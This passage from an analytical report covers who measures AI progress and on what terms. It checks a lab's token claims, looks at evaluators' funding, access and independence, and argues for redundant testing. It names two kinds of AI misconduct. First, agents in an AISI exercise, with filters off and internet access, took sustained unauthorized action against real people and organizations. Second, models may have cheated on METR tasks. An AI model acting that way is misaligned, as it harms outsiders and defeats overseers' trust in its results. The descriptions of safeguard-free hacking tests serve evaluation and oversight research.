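| Chips | 400,000 H100-equivalents (290,000–560,000), with 45% serving users (32–63%) at 500 tokens per second each (250–1,000) | 7.8 trillion (3.4–18 trillion) |
| Revenue | $5.5 billion a year ($5.0–6.1 billion), at $5 per million tokens written ($3.10–8.00) | 3.0 trillion (1.9–4.9 trillion) |
| Free users | 300 million a week, each sending 30 messages that get 700-token answers; the total could be off by a factor of two | 0.9 trillion (0.45–1.8 trillion) |

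The chip estimate is 400,000 × 0.45 × 500 × 86,400 seconds. Its inputs could be off by factors of 1.4, 1.4 and 2. If those errors are independent, the combined factor is 2.3, whose logarithm is the square root of the sum of the three factors' squared logarithms. If all three errors went in the same direction, the combined factor would be 3.9, and the range would widen to between 2 and 30 trillion.

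Alder's chips could plausibly generate 12 trillion tokens a day, but its known customers don't seem to use that many. Even at the top of their estimated ranges, paid and free use total only 6.7 trillion. If the ranges are right, at least 5.3 trillion tokens a day, or 44% of the claim, must come from something else. Alder may be counting its own staff's agents, tokens it gives to partners, or input tokens as well as output.

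The revenue estimate is useful only if the price per token comes from somewhere other than Alder's claim. An analyst who divided Alder's revenue by its claimed 12 trillion tokens a day would get about $1.26 per million tokens. Putting that price in the table would make the revenue estimate match the claim exactly, whether or not the claim was true.

The claim also limits how much computing Alder could have left for research. At 500 tokens per second per chip, generating 12 trillion tokens a day would take about 278,000 H100-equivalents, or 69% of Alder's chips. If Alder also told investors that at least half its computing went to research, the chips serving users would have to generate about 700 tokens per second each. An outsider could rent the same kind of chip and run an open-weight model of similar size to see whether that speed is realistic.

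## Who does the measuring, and on what terms

A small number of organizations make most of the outside measurements of AI. Some take money from labs, some use the labs' models for free, and some depend heavily on one donor or one government. These arrangements don't make their measurements wrong, but knowing about them helps a reader decide where to look for bias.

### Who pays

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from donations. Its *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Its total is about 96% of the money from listed donations with stated amounts.

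Epoch also takes paid work from the companies it measures. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and hired Epoch in 2026 to audit the benchmark's data. Google DeepMind and xAI have commissioned model evaluations, and Anthropic commissioned a small pilot for a benchmark. Before taking on a partner, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Epoch holds some chip and AI stocks, so it gains a little when the industry does well.

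METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier labs. It used to be open to gifts from lab employees, other than senior decision-makers, if those gifts made up less than half of its funding, as its founder, Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. METR does use "significant free tokens" from labs for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a lab stopped supplying them, METR would have to pay for the same work out of donations.

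People disagree about whether evaluators should accept payment from labs. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that labs should pay them fairly, as happens in larger and older industries. If labs pay nothing, donors are subsidizing some of the richest companies in the world, and the amount of testing depends on how much donors choose to give.

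Artificial Analysis makes its money from business subscriptions and private benchmarking for AI companies, according to Summify's summary of an interview with the founders. Some of the companies it ranks are therefore also its customers. Its listed investors include Adam D'Angelo, who has sat on OpenAI's board, and Nat Friedman, whom Meta hired in 2025. But its subscribers buy models from many labs and would have little reason to keep paying if they caught it favoring one.

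SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells its data center model to companies and doesn't publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Its estimates may be better than Epoch's, but only its customers can compare the two.

University researchers can usually publish what they like, but *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the price of testing reasoning models is making it hard for them to take part. Successful projects also leave universities. LM Arena, for example, began as a side project at UC Berkeley and became a company with $100 million in funding, according to Contrary Research's *LMArena*.

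Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, but both rely on the labs' goodwill for some of their access. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so a lab that disliked the results could withdraw. AISI also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

| Organization | Main funding | Money or credits from labs | Access | Control over publication | Data and code |
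|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donations | Paid projects | Mostly as a customer | Seeks editorial independence; some contracts limit disclosure | Mostly public; most FrontierMath problems private |
| METR | Donations and a small EU contract | Free tokens, no money | Public models; internal ones by agreement | Writes its own findings; labs can withhold non-public evidence | Time-horizon code and results public; some tasks private |
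| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions, private benchmarking, investors | Fees for private benchmarking | Mostly commercial services | Chooses what to publish; client work is private | Rankings free; fuller reports for subscribers |
| SemiAnalysis | Sales to companies | Unclear | Satellite images, without a lab's permission | Chooses what to publish | Data center model for customers only |
| Universities | Grants and university budgets | Varies | Mostly as customers | Usually the researchers' own | Varies |
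| AISI | UK government | Model access; payment terms unclear | Voluntary agreements | Unclear | Many testing tools public |
| CAISI | US government | Unclear | Downloaded models; closed ones by agreement | Unclear | Methods described; held-out tests private |

### What a lab's cooperation buys

In December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes a test that no ordinary customer could have run. The test used a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

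AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards off, which lets an evaluator measure skill alone. When a model refuses to attack a network, an evaluator can't tell whether it could have succeeded. Suppose a customer asks a model to break into a test network 20 times, and the lab's filters block 19 of the attempts. If the remaining attempt succeeds, the customer records a success rate of 5%. If the lab then loosens the filters to block only ten, the rate could rise to 50% without any change in the model's skill.

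AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards are on. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but that is too few to rule out a true success rate as low as 74%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the results are better evidence of improvement between the two models than of either model's ability to break into a real company.

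AISI has reported results on this network only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other labs' models too. If another lab declined to switch off its safeguards, AISI could not fairly compare that lab's models with OpenAI's.

Removing safeguards can also endanger people outside the test. In another cyber exercise, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and had the developers' filters switched off. The agents then took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. AISI published an incident report.

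Labs that share confidential information with evaluators expect them to protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. For unreleased models, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with. This makes leaks less likely, but a colleague who might have noticed a mistake may not know the test is happening.

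The effect of a lab's right to withhold evidence depends on how the lab uses it. The labs had no editorial control over METR's first Frontier Risk Report, according to backlist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's redactions to METR's later assessment removed much more. In both cases, readers knew roughly how much was missing only because METR could tell them.

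### Testing without permission

It is harder for a lab to influence a test run by an ordinary customer, because the lab has to notice the test first. It can't choose the questions or approve the report, and it has no partnership with the customer that it could threaten to cancel. But a customer can test only what the lab sells, and only under the lab's terms of service.

Software companies have long used contract terms against testers. Some database licenses contain DeWitt clauses, which forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission and are named after a computer scientist whose tests embarrassed Oracle. Labs' terms more commonly restrict what a tester does, for example by banning attempts to get around safeguards. Testers have to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work, but their attempts look like a criminal's to an automatic filter.

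A lab can close an outside tester's account. The film artist Reid Southen lost several accounts with the image-generation company Midjourney after showing that its software reproduced scenes from well-known films. Losing an account is especially damaging to a researcher who tests the same model every month, because it ends the series of results.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a "safe harbor" for good-faith testing. Labs would promise not to sue evaluators who followed rules for disclosing their findings, or suspend their accounts. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualified, so that a lab couldn't protect only the evaluators it favored. It is hard to tell evaluators from attackers who call themselves evaluators, so a lab has good reason not to accept everyone who claims to be one.

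US law only partly protects outside researchers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. Testing a chatbot for bias may not count as security research, though, and the policy doesn't stop a lab from suing or closing an account. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of AI research. It concluded that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

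Evaluators also have to keep their secret questions from leaking. To test an open-weight model on its private tasks, METR has to find a host that supports zero data retention and runs the model correctly.

### Small staffs and missing models

A METR time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR says it can't promise to cover every model. In August 2026 it still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without a published time horizon.

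METR tends to prioritize models it is assessing for risk. Its policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. A gap in the chart therefore doesn't mean that a model did badly or that a lab blocked the test.

Hiring more people is expensive because evaluators compete with labs for staff. Barnes wrote that fundraising limits METR's recruiting because pay at AI companies has risen so fast. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top labs, so donations to METR have to keep up with pay at the companies it evaluates.

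### What a redundant program would need

A redundant measurement program, parts of which already exist, would have enough teams measuring AI progress separately that if one made a mistake, lost its funding or fell out with a lab, another would still have a usable number.

The organizations that measure AI progress are least independent of one another in their funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both Epoch and METR. AISI has given money to METR and paid Epoch for work. METR hired Epoch in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark, and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, is now on METR's technical staff. None of this is improper, and people who know each other's methods may catch more mistakes. But a change in one funder's priorities could weaken several measures at once.

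At least two teams should also measure each key quantity. AISI and Epoch both estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber skills. AISI found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Epoch's October estimate of the gap was six to seven months. The estimates cover different models and dates, so they are only a rough check on each other. AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, which overlaps with part of METR's work. But no second team regularly tests models on METR's full range of tasks, which is one reason Costa found the public evidence so concentrated.

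Joint assessments provide less independent evidence than they may seem to. UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together, so the result was closer to one measurement than two. Separate publications can also overlap. The Federation of American Scientists study of data centers drew on Epoch's data center project, and its author had worked on that project.

Whenever a team changes its test, it should rerun a fixed set of older models to distinguish changes in the models from changes in the test. METR has done this for some models, but for fewer than the roughly 31 needed under Costa's estimate. At 1,000 runs each, 31 models would take 31,000 runs. The set would also have to rely on downloaded open-weight models, because labs eventually withdraw closed ones.

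Archiving raw data lets others find mistakes years later. METR publishes its time-horizon data and analysis code, and Epoch publishes logs for most of its own tests. An outside library should hold copies in case an organization closes. Private tasks need a sealed archive, because nobody can repeat the test without them.

Few teams fix their whole method in advance. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro. METR chooses and adjusts its scaffold on a small practice set before running the tasks that count toward the final score, which protects against tuning to that score. But its reviewers still decide after the runs which successes to disallow, so publishing the rules for those decisions before the runs would help.

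Publishing errors is the most developed accountability practice among those who measure AI progress. METR dates its corrections, Epoch announced the faults in FrontierMath, and AISI disclosed its own incident. Commercial trackers have more to lose from admitting a mistake, since a competitor can quote it to their customers.

### The case against paying twice

Duplicate evaluations use money and people that could go to untested models. A funder that can pay for 24 evaluations a year could cover 24 models once or 12 models twice. There is a strong case for covering more models when ones as prominent as GPT-5.5 are missing from METR's chart.

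A compromise is for one team to test 20 models and a second team to retest four of them, chosen at random after the first team has published. If the first team had made serious mistakes on five of the 20, the second would have a 72% chance of picking at least one of those five. It could easily miss a mistake on only one model.

Computing is sometimes the cheap part of an evaluation. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so another 12 would cost roughly $2,000. Building the network took specialists, and AISI would rather have them work on the next one. A second team could borrow the network and check AISI's runs for very little money, but it would probably inherit the setup error. Finding that kind of error may take people who build their own network, and there are few of them.
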